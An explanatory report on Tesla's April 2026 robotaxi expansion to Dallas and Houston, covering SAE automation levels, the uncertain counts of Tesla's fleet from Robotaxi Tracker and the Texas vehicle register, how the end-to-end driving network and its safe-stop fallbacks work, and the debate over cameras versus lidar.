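# Tesla's robotaxi launch in Dallas and Houston, April 2026

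## What is a robotaxi, and what had Tesla done before April 2026?

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives. Passengers order one through a phone app. Several companies run robotaxis in American cities, including Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk heads, launched a service called Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It expanded the service to Dallas and Houston on April 18, 2026. CTV News reported that Tesla posted videos of cars driving in both cities with nobody in the front seats. In Austin, after ten months of service, most of Tesla's cars still carried an employee.

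### The parts of the service

The car is a Model Y SUV. It runs a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that Tesla also sells to owners, who must supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, said in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), that the company was building an automated driving system from the owners' version. "Automated driving system" is the regulators' term for hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions.

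The app offers rides only inside a service area, a mapped zone also called a geofence. This zone is one of several limits that engineers together call the operational design domain, which can also include hours, weather and types of road. Tesla's first Austin rides ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, and its terms warned riders that bad weather might interrupt service, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Launches Invite-Only Robotaxi Service in Austin with 2025 Model Y Fleet*. A company may set these limits for business as well as technical reasons, so a larger service area is weak evidence of better software.

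A robotaxi service also needs people to check the cars, send them out, repair them, and deal with the police when one gets into trouble. Many of Tesla's cars also carry a safety monitor, an employee who watches the driving and can intervene. Other staff work remotely, providing either remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, an employee advises the car, which still drives itself. The engineers' standard gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane; an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the employee steers, brakes and accelerates.

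Tesla allows both. Its staff may take direct control only at 2 mph or less and may then drive at up to 10 mph, according to a March 2026 letter from Tesla to Senator Edward Markey, reported by TechSpot. How often they do so is unknown. Markey asked seven companies, including Tesla and Waymo, and all refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

### Level 2 and Level 4

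SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, publishes the usual scale for describing such systems. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, which differ in how they divide the work between the system and a human.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes for a moment | Drives |
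| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and corrects |
| 3 | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Stays ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving, within set conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever an ordinary driver could | Rides as a passenger |

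Most of the argument about Tesla concerns the difference between Level 2 and Level 4. In both, the software steers and works the pedals, so the two can look identical from the back seat for miles. A Level 2 system recognises only some of what happens on the road, and the human must catch the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to pay attention, and the system must handle its own failures, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

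FSD (Supervised), the version in customers' cars, is a Level 2 system. In a filing to California's transport regulator, Tesla (2025) wrote that the driver is fully responsible at all times. If the driver seems inattentive, the system switches itself off for the rest of the trip. The Next Web (2026) reported that Tesla has certified its Austin robotaxis as Level 4 but has not disclosed how it arrived at that rating.

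Under SAE International's standard, the manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what it designed the system to do. No outside body has to agree, because SAE holds that no set of tests could settle the level. A system designed for Level 4 keeps that level during road tests even if a person supervises it and sometimes steps in, so the standard does not support a common objection to the Austin service. Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxis are officially powered by human drivers as it launches ride-hailing* (2025), from a news site that covers electric cars and has often criticised Tesla, argued that an employee watching from the front seat makes the system a supervised one, and therefore not Level 4.

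The objection is still valid as a point about evidence, because a completed trip with a monitor in the car cannot show that the software would have managed alone. Tesla's choice of "4" doesn't show this either, since the level records an intention.

Remote driving also complicates classification. A system is Level 3 if it needs a remote human to rescue it from a failure, but it can be Level 4 if it stops safely by itself before a human drives the car away. Tesla's 2 mph rule appears to fit Level 4, but without figures on how often staff take over, outsiders cannot check how the cars behave in practice.

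### Austin, June 2025

Tesla opened the Austin service on June 22, 2025. It picked a friendly group of small investors and social media influencers as the first riders, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors*. *Tesla robotaxi roundup* (Juurikas, 2025) estimated that the service area covered about 20 square miles. Nobody outside the company knew exactly how many cars were in the service. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had said he wanted around a dozen, while Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) put the fleet at ten.

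Each car had an empty driver's seat and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. It was never entirely clear what the monitor could do from there. Wccftech (2025) described "emergency stop" and "pull over" commands on the car's screen. Viewers of the riders' livestreams noticed monitors gripping a handle on the passenger's side, and Engadget reported that it might hide emergency controls but could not confirm this. The monitor sat away from the wheel and pedals, which suggests they could stop the car more easily than drive it.

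Tesla then enlarged the Austin service area in July and twice in August, when it reached 173 square miles by Tesla's figure. The company also announced that it had increased the Austin fleet by 50 percent, but it had never disclosed the number of cars, as Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025) noted. A further expansion in late October brought the area to about 243 square miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Austin Robotaxi Geofence by Nearly 50%* (2025), which made it roughly twelve times the size of the original zone. The boundary did not change again until June 2026, if the list of expansions in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) is complete.

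### The Bay Area, July 2025

Five weeks after the Austin opening, Tesla began offering rides around San Francisco through the same app. There, an employee sat in the driver's seat and drove with the help of FSD (Supervised), and at first only invited riders could book, according to the local television report *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Bay Area with drivers* (Fuentes, 2025).

The reason was legal. In March 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger transport in the state, had given Tesla the kind of permit that charter-car companies hold, which covers ordinary cars with human drivers. The commission told ABC7 News (*Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*) that carrying the public in an autonomous vehicle takes further permits, even if there is a safety driver at the wheel and the ride is free, and that Tesla had none of them.

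Tesla told the commission that its service had completed more than 40,000 rides in California by the end of October 2025, and that drivers had engaged FSD (Supervised) at some point in nearly all of them. Riders learned when they signed up that the trip would use a Level 2 system. Waymo wanted the commission to require such services to file the same quarterly reports as autonomous ones. Tesla (2025) objected in a second filing that this "would conflate distinct technologies", because California law does not count Level 2 cars as autonomous vehicles.

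Tesla was promoting an autonomous taxi in Texas while telling California that its taxis there were not autonomous. The two positions are consistent, since the cars in the two states had different people in different seats. But because the services share an app and a name, it is easy to credit the driverless project with rides that humans drove. The California arrangement also keeps data out of public view. A commission official confirmed in March 2026 that the reporting rules for autonomous vehicles do not apply to Tesla's service, according to Electrek (2026).

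### The first rides without a monitor

In December 2025 Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. Members of the public began riding without a safety monitor on January 22, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported. Musk missed his forecast that the service would be operating widely in several metropolitan areas by the end of 2025.

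Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote that "a few" cars would run without a safety monitor on board at first and that their share of the fleet would rise over time, according to Claims Journal (2026). Musk worded his announcement with some care, saying there was no safety monitor "in the car". A rider's video showed at least one other car following the taxi, and The Drive (2026) reported that Tesla staff were riding in it. Although no employee was on board during those January trips, employees were watching from a few car lengths back.

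Electrek (2026) reported that until June 2026, Tesla confined its cars without monitors to a small part of South Austin, while cars with monitors covered the whole service area.

### Austin on the eve of the expansion

Whether Tesla was running a "driverless taxi service in Austin" by April 2026 depended on the definition of nearly every word in that phrase. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* reported that more than 40 Tesla robotaxis were operating in a 244-square-mile area of Austin, or about one car for every six square miles. Only about a dozen of them had no employee inside, and none of those driverless cars were available to riders in the north of the city.

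Axios placed the employee "behind the wheel", which conflicts with most other reports. eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, citing Tesla, put the monitors in the front passenger seat in most of a fleet of roughly 50 cars, and accounts of the June 2025 opening also put them there. Briefly's *Tesla expands Robotaxi geofence, but not the garage*, a news aggregator's copy of an earlier article, reports that monitors moved to the driver's seat for freeway trips, which may explain the conflict. The passenger seat was probably the normal place on city streets, and Axios either had freeway trips in mind or used "safety driver" loosely. The seat matters because a person at the wheel can take over the driving at once.

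The word "launch" is just as broad, and Tesla's launches have marked different stages of the technology. Tesla launched in Austin in June 2025 with selected riders and an employee in every car. It launched in the Bay Area with human drivers. In January 2026 it launched again in Austin, this time with no monitor in a few of the cars.

Tesla published no running total of the cars in service, so the usual substitute is Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts cars from riders' sightings and public data. Its figures depend heavily on the period counted. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* reported that, at the end of April, the site had recorded 25 driverless Teslas in Texas since the start, 19 of them in Austin. Only about 17 of the 25 had been active in the previous week. The cumulative total doesn't fall when Tesla withdraws a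 car, so it overstates the fleet on any given day. An active car may also be parked for most of the day. Electrek had reported in February that the driverless cars were operating less than 30 percent of the time.

The same site listed 165 active Tesla robotaxis across all locations, counting a car as active if someone had seen it within 30 days. About two-thirds of them (107) were in the Bay Area, where they had a human driver at the wheel. There was no official figure for Texas until May 28, 2026, when new state rules required Tesla to register its vehicles. Tesla registered 42 for the whole state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). This suggests that the outside counts from April were roughly right.

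## What did Tesla launch on April 18, and how many cars were running?

Tesla announced the new service on Saturday, April 18, when its Robotaxi account on X posted "Robotaxi now rolling out in Dallas & Houston". Mahoning Matters' *Tesla Adds Two Unsupervised Robotaxi Cities as It Pushes Beyond EVs* reproduced the post. CTV News reported that Musk reposted it and added "Try Tesla Robotaxi in Dallas & Houston!"

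Tesla attached footage and two maps showing the boundaries of the service areas. CTV News counted two videos, while *Tesla brings its robotaxi service to Dallas and Houston* (TechCrunch) and *Tesla launches robotaxis in Dallas and Houston, and oops, it’s already unavailable* (Hawkins 2026, The Verge) described a single 14-second video. Every account describes Model Ys driving with nobody in the front seats. Tesla did not give a fleet size or prices.

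Tesla also did not say in the post whether the cars in the new cities would carry safety monitors. Two days after the launch, Dnistran called this unclear in *Tesla’s Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston*, an article for the car site InsideEVs. The doubt was reasonable, since a clip of an empty car shows only that one car drove empty once, and most of the Austin fleet still had an employee on board. Later evidence suggests that both new cities started without monitors. Hawkins described a video that an X user posted from Dallas that weekend, apparently showing a robotaxi with no one supervising from inside. At the end of April, Electrek reported three cars in each city and classed all six as driverless. If that is right, Tesla skipped the initial stage with monitors in Dallas and Houston, which had lasted seven months in Austin.

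Riders also did not need an invitation. According to Axios, Tesla announced that anyone inside the service area who had the app could request a ride.

Tesla was due to report its first-quarter results the following Wednesday, and both Axios and Hawkins remarked on the timing. Hawkins wrote that some people were calling the launch a stock pump. He recalled that Tesla had started rides without monitors in Austin a few days before its previous results, that the share price rose, and that the rides soon disappeared after the results. Such news matters to investors because, as CTV News noted, much of Tesla's US$1.3 trillion valuation depends on its bet on AI and robotics. But two announcements before two earnings reports are weak evidence of motive, since a company that has reached a real milestone also has good reason to announce it before speaking to investors. The pattern is a better reason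 to distrust any count of cars based on launch week alone.

### Where the cars could go

According to Axios, Tesla's Houston service area covered part of northwest Harris County, including Jersey Village, Willowbrook and 5.5 miles of a suburban highway called FM 1960, and was nearly 14 miles from downtown. The area was about 25 square miles. Residents could take a robotaxi for local trips but not to get downtown.

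The Dallas area was much more central. It covered all of downtown and several districts to the north, including Highland Park, a wealthy town mostly surrounded by Dallas.

Tesla did not answer Axios's questions about its Houston operations, so its reason for starting in the suburbs there is unknown. It may have chosen them because suburban roads are easier for the software, though it included all of downtown Dallas on the same day, which suggests it has no general policy of avoiding city centres. Waymo's limited service in Houston already covered 23 square miles, including downtown and the inner districts of Montrose and the Heights.

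Published estimates of the two areas differ slightly:

| City | Estimated area | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 31 square miles | Hawkins; Dnistran |
| Houston | 25 square miles | Hawkins; Dnistran |
| Houston | About 24 square miles | Axios |

All three outlets took their figures from Robotaxi Tracker. Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026) also gives an estimate of 25 square miles for Houston, from users who analysed Tesla's maps on the day. The difference between 24 and 25 square miles is within what one would expect when people trace a boundary from a picture. The agreement doesn't prove much, because the map images were the only thing anyone had to measure.

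The two new service areas together covered about 56 square miles, less than a quarter of Tesla's Austin service area at the time, though each was larger than the roughly 20 square miles Tesla started with in Austin. The number of cars limited the service more than the size of the areas did.

### The first weekend

By the Monday after the launch, Robotaxi Tracker had recorded one Model Y in Dallas and one in Houston, Dnistran reported. The count for Austin was 46, according to Hawkins. In a slightly later article, Axios reported two cars in Houston.

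Even those few cars were hard to book. Hawkins reported that the tracker's data showed cars were briefly available at times in the new cities on Sunday afternoon and evening, and that by Monday morning the site listed both cities as "unavailable".

Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* explains that an automated program repeatedly checks Tesla's service from fixed points on the map. The program records the service as available at a point only if Tesla's app returns a waiting time in minutes. If the app reports high demand or returns an error, the program records the service there as unavailable. In a city with one robotaxi, the service will therefore look unavailable whenever that car has a passenger and the app stops offering a waiting time to the next customer. It will look the same if Tesla has parked the car or switched the service off.

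The Monday reading shows that the app was not offering rides at the places and times the program checked, but not that Tesla had withdrawn from either city. Nobody seems to have confirmed the reading by other means that day. The monitoring was also new. A week before the launch, the site was collecting waiting times only in Austin and the Bay Area, so it must have added Dallas and Houston in a hurry.

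The 46 vehicles that Hawkins described as "available" in Austin were probably cars that people had logged as part of the service, not cars waiting for customers. The site separately estimates how many cars are idle at a given moment, and the worked examples in its methodology give answers between zero and four.

Hawkins pointed out that robotaxi companies often begin in a new city with a handful of cars. Joann Muller, who covers transport for Axios, called Tesla's approach "pretty conservative" and said the company started small because its software still needed work. One car is enough to show that the software can complete trips on unfamiliar streets, and a company that is unsure of its software ought to start with few. But one car cannot provide a taxi service to an area of 25 or 31 square miles, because no one else can book a ride while it is in use.

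### How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars

Nearly every number in the launch coverage came from this one website. According to Landymore, in *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running*, Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University, built it to track Tesla's Austin service using data from the Robotaxi app. It later grew to cover Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

The site depends on volunteers, who photograph robotaxis they see and submit each picture with the licence plate number and the area. A moderator checks that the plate has a valid format, the photograph looks genuine and the car is not already in the database, then adds the car with a "first spotted" date. Later sightings and trip reports, which also need a picture, update its "last spotted" date.

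This procedure is good at preventing invented cars and double counting because each plate identifies one vehicle, but it misses cars that no volunteer has photographed. According to the methodology, the figures "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size".

News reports have drawn several different counts from the same database, often under the single word "fleet". The state of Texas later added another.

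| Count | What puts a car in it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cars ever seen | A volunteer has reported it at least once | Does not fall when Tesla withdraws a car |
| Cars seen recently | A volunteer has reported it in the past 7 or 30 days | Depends on how many people are looking |
| Driverless cars | Observers have reported it running with no employee inside | The same car may carry a monitor on another day |
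| Registered cars | Tesla has put it on the state's list | The car may not be carrying passengers |

The count depends heavily on the length of the period. If Tesla takes a car off the road the day after someone photographs it, the car stays in the 30-day count for another four weeks. A seven-day count drops such cars sooner, but it misses any working car that nobody reported that week. The site also separates "rider vehicles", which the public can book, from test vehicles. Moderators classify the cars by visible signs, such as a "test vehicle" marking, or by information they consider reliable.

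Classifying a car as driverless is harder than identifying it. The methodology lists each car's plate, colours, area and number of trips, among other details, but not whether an employee was on board. The driverless count must therefore depend on what riders and bystanders reported about particular trips.

The site also has a way of estimating the number of active cars without any sightings. It relies on the waiting times that Tesla's app quotes at the fixed points. A short wait implies that a car is close by, so the program converts each wait into a radius within which there should be a car. It then works out two limits:

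- For the upper limit, it imagines cars standing at the fixed points and finds the smallest number that could account for every quoted wait.
- For the lower limit, it looks for the largest group of points that are too far apart, given their waits, for any one car to serve two of them. Each of those points needs a car of its own.

The published estimate is the geometric mean of the two limits, which is the square root of their product, so limits of 4 and 9 cars would give an estimate of 6. This method can detect cars that no one has photographed. But it estimates the smallest fleet that would explain the waits, not the whole fleet, and it will be wrong if Tesla's app quotes longer waits than customers face. It is also of little use with only one or two cars, since most of the points will then return no waiting time.

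The site may not be fully independent of Tesla. In February 2026 Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that McKanna had taken an internship with Tesla's Robotaxi team. The agency is not a strong source, but if the report is correct, the person who built the main outside count of Tesla's cars had gone to work for the company. The site's methodology, last updated on April 11, still gave a contact address in McKanna's name. This doesn't show that anyone altered the data, and the counts that followed were unflattering to Tesla. Outsiders can also see from the published method where the numbers come from, although they cannot easily repeat the sightings.

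The site's record on Waymo is a much clearer problem. On the weekend of Tesla's launch, it showed 16 Waymo cars in Dallas and one in Houston. Hawkins called these estimates. Dnistran, also citing the tracker, wrote that Waymo operated a single robotaxi in Houston and that its presence in the two cities was "not much bigger than Tesla's". But according to the site's methodology, its list of Waymo vehicles is incomplete and coverage varies a lot from city to city. The site's charts of the two companies also aren't directly comparable, because the Tesla chart is based on photographs of cars, while the Waymo growth chart uses totals announced by Waymo or reported in the press.

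The uneven coverage is likely due in part to the many Tesla fans and investors who film their rides and look out for new cars. The site may therefore have missed a smaller share of Tesla's cars than of Waymo's. A count of one Tesla and one Waymo in Houston could be nearly right for Tesla but far too low for Waymo.

### From one car to three

By the end of April, the tracker had recorded 25 driverless Teslas in Texas, six of them in Dallas and Houston, according to Electrek.

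| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Austin | Dallas | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Cars listed on the tracker | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| April 30 | Driverless cars ever seen | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| May 28 | Cars on the state register | 42 in all of Texas | | |

The Austin count fell from 46 to 19 in ten days, but the fleet did not shrink by that much. The 46 evidently included cars with monitors, and the 19 did not. The two rows are easier to compare for Dallas and Houston, because every car that observers had reported there seems to have been driverless.

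Growth from one car to three is large as a percentage but small in absolute terms, and some of it may not be real. Volunteers need time to find cars in a new city, so some of the cars they spotted later may already have been running on April 18. The count of three could also overstate how many cars were on the road at the same time, since the sightings were spread over twelve days. The evidence for April supports only a rough estimate of one to a few cars per city.

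### The state's count

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) opened a register on May 28, 2026, under a new state law on commercial driverless vehicles. It listed 42 Tesla vehicles and 577 Waymo vehicles. Two other self-driving companies, Avride and Nuro, had 317 vehicles and 47 vehicles respectively, according to *Waymo dominates autonomous vehicle registrations as Tesla trails behind* (2026).

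Bloomberg's report, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), described the 42 Teslas as "operating as robotaxis". Quartz (2026) called them vehicles authorised for autonomous ride-hailing, which is closer to what a registration means. Quartz also noted that the law covers companies testing vehicles as well as those offering rides. Nuro, for example, had more vehicles on the list than Tesla, although in April Axios had described Nuro's cars on Houston's streets as test vehicles.

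According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, operators add and delete vehicles on their own lists once the department has approved them. Authorisation is free. Each vehicle needs a title, registration and insurance, but a company has little other reason to keep its list short and may add cars long before it needs them.

Platform Aeronaut's *Methodology*, which describes an independent website that tracks the register, says the state lists each car's vehicle identification number (VIN), model year, make and model. Each car has its own VIN, so the vehicles on the register can be counted exactly. It cautions against treating the date the site first detected a VIN as the date the car entered service. The site also checks the VINs against a federal catalogue, which can confirm that a VIN belongs to a Model Y, for example, but not that the car has carried a passenger.

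The number of driverless cars in service should lie between the tracker's count and the register's. If Tesla follows the law, every car it runs commercially without a driver should be on the register, so the number listed is a maximum. The tracker's sightings give a minimum, at least over a short period, because a car photographed this week was on the road this week.

Electrek's late-April figures imply that the tracker's volunteers had seen 58 Teslas outside the Bay Area within 30 days, presumably all in Texas. The tracker's cumulative count of driverless cars was 25. The first official figure, Tesla's 42 registrations four weeks later, falls between those two numbers.

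TxDMV requires authorisation for carrying passengers "without a human driver", and it is unclear whether that includes a car with a monitor in the passenger seat. If Tesla registered only the cars it meant to run without a monitor, then volunteers had missed some of them in April or Tesla added more in May. If Tesla registered every robotaxi in the state, the 30-day count of 58 was too high, perhaps because it still included cars that Tesla had moved or retired. The published figures don't show which of these happened. In either case, the tracker's count was correct in putting Tesla's Texas fleet in the dozens rather than the hundreds.

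The comparison casts more doubt on the tracker's count for Waymo. The register does not list vehicles by city, so it doesn't show how many of the 577 were in Houston, and some were probably test cars. Even so, it is hard to believe that a company with hundreds of cars in the state was serving 23 square miles of its largest city with a single car less than six weeks earlier.

### When the register ran ahead of the sightings

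In May the official and unofficial counts of Tesla's cars were fairly close. By September they were far apart, and now the register was much the larger. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, an article for Electrek, gave four figures for September 22:

- Tesla had 476 vehicles on the Texas register.
- Observers had matched 265 of these to plates seen on the road.
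- They had seen 179 of them within the past 30 days.
- They had recorded only 8 cars carrying passengers in Austin within the past seven days.

Lambert rightly wrote that a registration is only a number in a database, but he also took the last figure as the true state of the Austin service, which is doubtful. The article reports that Tesla held an event in Austin on September 3 for the Cybercab, its new two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and invited supporters and social media influencers to ride in it. The weekly count of cars seen carrying riders rose above 100, from between 20 and 40 for most of the year, then dropped to 8 after the influencers went home and the videos stopped. The count would have dropped even if every car had kept running, because many of the people reporting sightings had left.

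Mileage offers a rough check. According to a Tesla safety report cited by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), the company's Dallas cars drove 608,130 miles without a monitor between January 22 and October 18, and its Austin cars drove more. The Austin cars must therefore have averaged at least 2,200 miles a day over that period. Eight cars would each have had to drive about 280 miles every day, which is a lot for a city taxi that stops for passengers and charging. The figures come from Tesla, and one week in September may have been much quieter than the average, but they suggest that eight is a minimum and probably not a good estimate.

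The gap between cars registered and cars logged by riders was largest for the Cybercab. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, including 285 on November 26, Thanksgiving Day. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) and IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026) both reported the total, which IT之家 attributed to TxDMV data. Hale also reported that riders had logged 518 Cybercabs, fewer than half the number registered, and is the only source for that figure.

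Some of the other 589 cars may have been too new for volunteers to have found. Hale was writing three days after the Thanksgiving batch of 285 cars, which would account for almost half of the gap if volunteers had found none of them. The gap is therefore not proof that Tesla registered the cars merely for show. The 518 may also include cars that weren't carrying passengers, because people can photograph a Cybercab on a test drive.

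Tesla adds cars in large batches, so the register is a poor guide to changes from week to week. Tesla had 573 Cybercabs registered from the end of October until the afternoon of November 17, when it added 200 at once, according to IT之家. It went from 15 vehicles behind Waymo on the register to 186 ahead. IT之家 noted that a registration does not show where a car will operate or whether it has begun to carry passengers. A video from the previous weekend showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot, when the public could ride in one only in Austin.

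## How does the car drive with nobody in the front seat?

According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* web page, the rider enters a destination inside the service area in the app, looks at the fare and waiting time, and confirms. The car drives to the pick-up point and waits for up to seven minutes. The rider checks the licence plate, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps "Start Ride".

Much of the public information about what the car does next comes from Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual for police officers and firefighters. This version is dated April 27, nine days after the Dallas and Houston launch. The manual describes how Tesla designed the car to behave, but the car may not always behave that way.

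### From camera images to steering

In the transcript *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team describes the driving system. Video from the car's eight cameras goes into a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers have written. The network also receives sound, the car's speed and steering position, and directions from the navigation system. It sends the car a new steering angle and a new amount of acceleration or braking 36 times a second.

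Engineers call this an end-to-end system. In the older, modular design, one program identifies the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. Elluswamy argued that too much information is lost between the parts. His example was a puddle on a two-way road. Engineers can write one rule against driving through puddles and another against entering the oncoming lane, but the right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the view is clear enough to tell. He thinks a network that takes in the whole scene handles such trade-offs better than separate rules.

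Thirty seconds of driving comes to about two billion tokens, the small units into which engineers divide a network's input, and the network has to reduce them to two numbers. A drawback of this design is that the network can learn to respond to the wrong things, for example by braking for something that merely happened to be there when human drivers braked.

Tesla tries to prevent this with data from its customers' cars. Elluswamy said the fleet could supply 500 years of driving every day, but most of it is dull, so Tesla collects only unusual moments, such as a fire engine crossing the road. To test a new version, engineers connect it to a second network that generates video for all eight cameras and responds to the steering. They can replay a case where an older version passed too close to a pedestrian and check whether the new one keeps its distance. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest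 part. The simulator also learned from recorded driving, so it may be least accurate in the rare situations where testing matters most.

Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that many automotive engineers worry that they cannot interpret end-to-end systems. Elluswamy answers that engineers can make the same network produce a 3D model of the car's surroundings, or an explanation in words, and compare this with what the car did. That should help them find errors. It helps less while the car is driving, because a full explanation takes too long to produce when the car must react at once.

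The network receives the route as one of its inputs, so an odd route does not necessarily mean that the network drives badly. In May 2026 a car took a reporter to downtown Dallas on surface streets instead of the expressway, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*. Tesla may have kept its cars off the expressway.

The cars also do not always keep to the speed limit. William White, the police lieutenant who oversees autonomous-vehicle safety in Austin, told Reuters that the cars consistently drove 5 mph over it on test rides in 2025. Tesla told him that keeping up with traffic was safer. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its system strictly follows posted limits, in a letter his office included with those of six other companies in *Company responses to RAO letter* (2026).

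At the destination, the car shifts into Park and flashes its hazard lights. Once the passengers get out and close the doors, it drives to a parking lot or a charging station.

### When the car cannot go on

A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Tesla describes several versions of this in the manual:

- If the car loses its data connection or some of its hardware fails, it flashes its hazard lights at about twice the normal rate and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place.
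- If extreme weather catches it during a trip, it pulls over and parks, and staff come to its aid. It takes no new bookings when Tesla expects such weather.
- If it detects a collision, it stops, switches off self-driving, unlocks the doors and opens a voice connection to Tesla's staff.
- If a police car follows it with lights and siren on, it pulls over, switches off self-driving and lowers the front windows.

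Riders can end a trip early by tapping "Pull Over". Tesla says on its page *Get Support With Robotaxi* that the car stops in its lane after a collision, and that staff call 911 if nobody inside answers them.

The car stops automatically, but after a crash or a police stop it cannot resume driving until an employee has reviewed the incident and switched the system back on.

### The owners' version and the taxi version

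In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (October 2025), Elluswamy said that the same neural networks power the owners' cars and the robotaxis. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, describes the taxi software as a modified version of FSD. Both accounts can be true, since Tesla could adjust a network for taxi work without building a new one. Tesla has explained little about what it changed.

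The driverless version differs most clearly from the owners' version in what happens when the software makes a mistake. Tesla's cars in the Bay Area run the owners' version, and Tesla told California's regulator that its drivers there could override the software at any time during a power outage. A driverless car in Dallas has nobody to do that, so it needs the automatic stops described above and a link to staff elsewhere. The taxi service also needs functions that a privately owned car doesn't, such as remote door locks and temporary no-go zones.

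### Does it work anywhere?

Musk has said Tesla's technology "works anywhere" and has criticised Waymo for making detailed maps and testing at length before entering a new market, Reuters reported. His claim has some merit. Tesla's network does not depend on a detailed map of each city, and owners already use FSD over a far larger area than any robotaxi company serves. Tesla also apparently started in Dallas and Houston without monitors.

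But owners supervise the software, and Tesla restricts where it may drive alone. In October 2025 Elluswamy said the Austin service ran without a person at the wheel only below 40 mph. By April 2026, according to the manual, Tesla had designed the cars to drive on freeways and rural roads, at all hours, in light and moderate rain, fog or snow, but not in heavy rain, in flooding or on icy roads. The service it actually offered was much more limited. In Dallas, a support agent told the Reuters reporter that a downtown area inside the published map was "restricted".

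Tesla also works with cities before it launches, though it does less mapping than Waymo. Fortune (2025), citing emails it obtained, reported that Tesla engineers had been in regular contact with Austin officials since 2024. About a month before the Austin launch, Tesla drove a robotaxi beside emergency vehicles on a closed street, with members of the city's autonomous vehicle group taking part. Neither the fire department nor the transportation department had yet received Tesla's guide for emergency crews.

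Much less is known about the preparations in Dallas and Houston, but officials there can use the procedures in the manual. If a road closes, a police officer or firefighter can phone Tesla with the coordinates, and Tesla will keep its cars at least 1,000 feet away for about an hour, or longer on request. Tesla also offers emergency crews training in person or online, according to its *First Responder Information for Robotaxi* page. These preparations take less time than mapping a city, but someone has to repeat them in every new place.

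Musk's claim is broader than the evidence supports. The software can probably drive a car through most American cities, but Tesla still has to decide, place by place, where it trusts the software to drive alone.

### Cameras alone, or lidar, radar and maps as well

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Waymo's also carry radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which measures it with laser pulses. Waymo combines these with detailed maps.

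Elluswamy's best argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes. He said in February that self-driving is "not a sensor problem" but an AI problem, because the images already contain the necessary information and the hard part is extracting it. He thinks engineers turned to other sensors in the 2000s because AI was too weak then. Cameras are also cheap, which matters because Tesla wants to put the system in every car it sells.

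The comparison with people shows that driving by sight is possible, but not whether these cameras and this network can match a careful driver, or whether extra sensors would make the car safer than that driver.

The best argument for adding lidar and detailed maps is redundancy. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said its system has redundant sensors, computers and software. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it, and glare or darkness can spoil the picture. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. If one kind of sensor misses a pedestrian, another may detect them. A detailed map provides a similar check by giving the car information about lanes and permitted turns before it arrives, but somebody has to make the map and keep it current.

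Waymo has a much stronger safety record. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor by the end of September 2026, according to Motorhead. That is too few to measure how often rare, severe crashes happen. Waymo's record isn't enough to settle the argument about sensors, because the two companies also differ in software, maps, operating areas and years of practice, and nobody has published a trial of the same system with and without lidar. Waymo has also faced restrictions despite its equipment. In November 2026 it took its cars off all US highways after a ban in California, according to a headline on InsideEVs.

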